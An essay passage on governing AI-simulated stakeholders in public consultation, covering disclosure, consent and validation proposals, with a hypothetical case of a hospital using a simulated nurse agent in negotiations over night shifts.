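Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, reports that AI tools used in democratic deliberation have no established international standard or certification scheme. Voting technology, by comparison, has international monitoring norms. Weinberg adds that public bodies routinely waive or make poor use of their rights to audit suppliers' algorithms. Organisations that want to simulate stakeholders must therefore rely mostly on voluntary guidance and researchers' proposals.

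Partnership on AI's advice on disclosure protects people who talk to a chatbot. The organisation recommends telling them that it is an AI, letting them choose a human interviewer, and not using chatbots for highly sensitive topics such as experiences of violence. It considers synthetic participants useful for training staff and finding faults in draft questions.

Rountree and Gastil also want whoever runs a simulation to tell the people with a stake in the decision what software, training data and prompts it used, how many times it ran, and how the results are informing the decision. Disclosing the number of runs would show when a manager had run five simulations and reported only one. The training data is harder to disclose because many companies do not reveal what they trained their models on.

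Luo and colleagues set the most demanding conditions. They argue that affected communities should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model. The organisation that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and the official record should name who made each important choice. Before the results inform policy, the communities should receive them in plain language and have a formal opportunity to contest them. Meeting all these conditions could take as long as an ordinary consultation, which would remove much of the reason for simulating one. That much time may be justified when a simulation will influence a major policy, but it would be excessive for a facilitator's practice session.

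Consent is harder to arrange than disclosure. A hospital can ask a nurse for permission before building an agent from that nurse's interview. It should also explain where the interview will go, since Rountree and Gastil warn that personal information entered into these systems may end up in future training data. But a generic nursing agent portrays no particular person, so no individual can consent to it. Agnew and colleagues' proposal suits this case better, because nurses as a group would help set the agenda and then monitor whether the agents represent their concerns, with the power to object and seek redress.

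### A decision on nurse staffing

Suppose St. Francis wants to spend less on temporary staff by giving its own nurses two extra night shifts a month. It could consult a simulated nurse instead of the nurses' elected representative, or it could use the simulated nurse to prepare for a meeting with the nurses.

Hospital boards often do lack a nurse. *What Nurses Bring to Hospital and Health System Boards*, Baviskar's interview for the American Hospital Association, cites a 2022 survey in which 43% of hospitals had at least one nurse on the board, up from 37% in 2018. But every hospital employs nurses, so St. Francis could fill the seat by inviting one.

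Melissa Fitzpatrick, a nurse on the board of UNC Health Rex in North Carolina, described to Baviskar work that goes well beyond giving a nurse's opinion. Fitzpatrick explains charts through stories about what happens to patients, and spoke up for staff when attention shifted from their pandemic work to the cost of overtime and temporary labour. Fitzpatrick also asks managers hard questions and can then assure the board that they have investigated a problem properly. An accurate agent could produce similar stories and questions, but the board would have less reason to rely on its assurance, because an agent has no reputation to lose if it is wrong.

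However, a nurse on a board does not automatically represent other nurses. The hospital's leadership wanted someone with business experience and a national presence. Fitzpatrick speaks up for nurses but was not elected by them, so the objection about authorisation also applies to some human directors, though not to elected representatives.

Suppose St. Francis uses the agent in place of that representative, and it correctly predicts that the nurses would accept the extra shifts for a 3% pay rise. The hospital could afford 8%. In an ordinary negotiation, neither side knows the other's limit, and they might settle at 5% or 6%. With the agent, the board can test offers and stop at 3%, so the simulation's accuracy leaves the nurses worse off. Luo and colleagues describe the same danger on a larger scale. A model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government improve its services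 for them or plan more effective deportations.

If the agent is inaccurate, the board might record in its minutes that it considered the nurses' perspective, yet approve shifts that the nurses then refuse to work.

Using the agent to prepare for a meeting avoids most of these difficulties. The agent might generate the objection that extra night shifts would leave too few experienced nurses on the day wards, and managers could check staffing figures beforehand. At the meeting, the nurses could say they had no such concern, raise a different one or reject the plan altogether. Because only they could agree to anything on their own behalf, a mistake by the agent would waste little more than some preparation time.

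Managers could still use a rehearsal to estimate the lowest offer the nurses would accept, and the agent's objections could shape the agenda. St. Francis could reduce both risks by sending the nurses the prompt and every transcript in advance, and by letting them rehearse against an agent playing the finance chief. The nurses might also decide that some routine matters do not justify a meeting and allow a simulation to speak for them. The objection about standing would then be much weaker, provided the nurses could inspect what the agent said and withdraw their permission.
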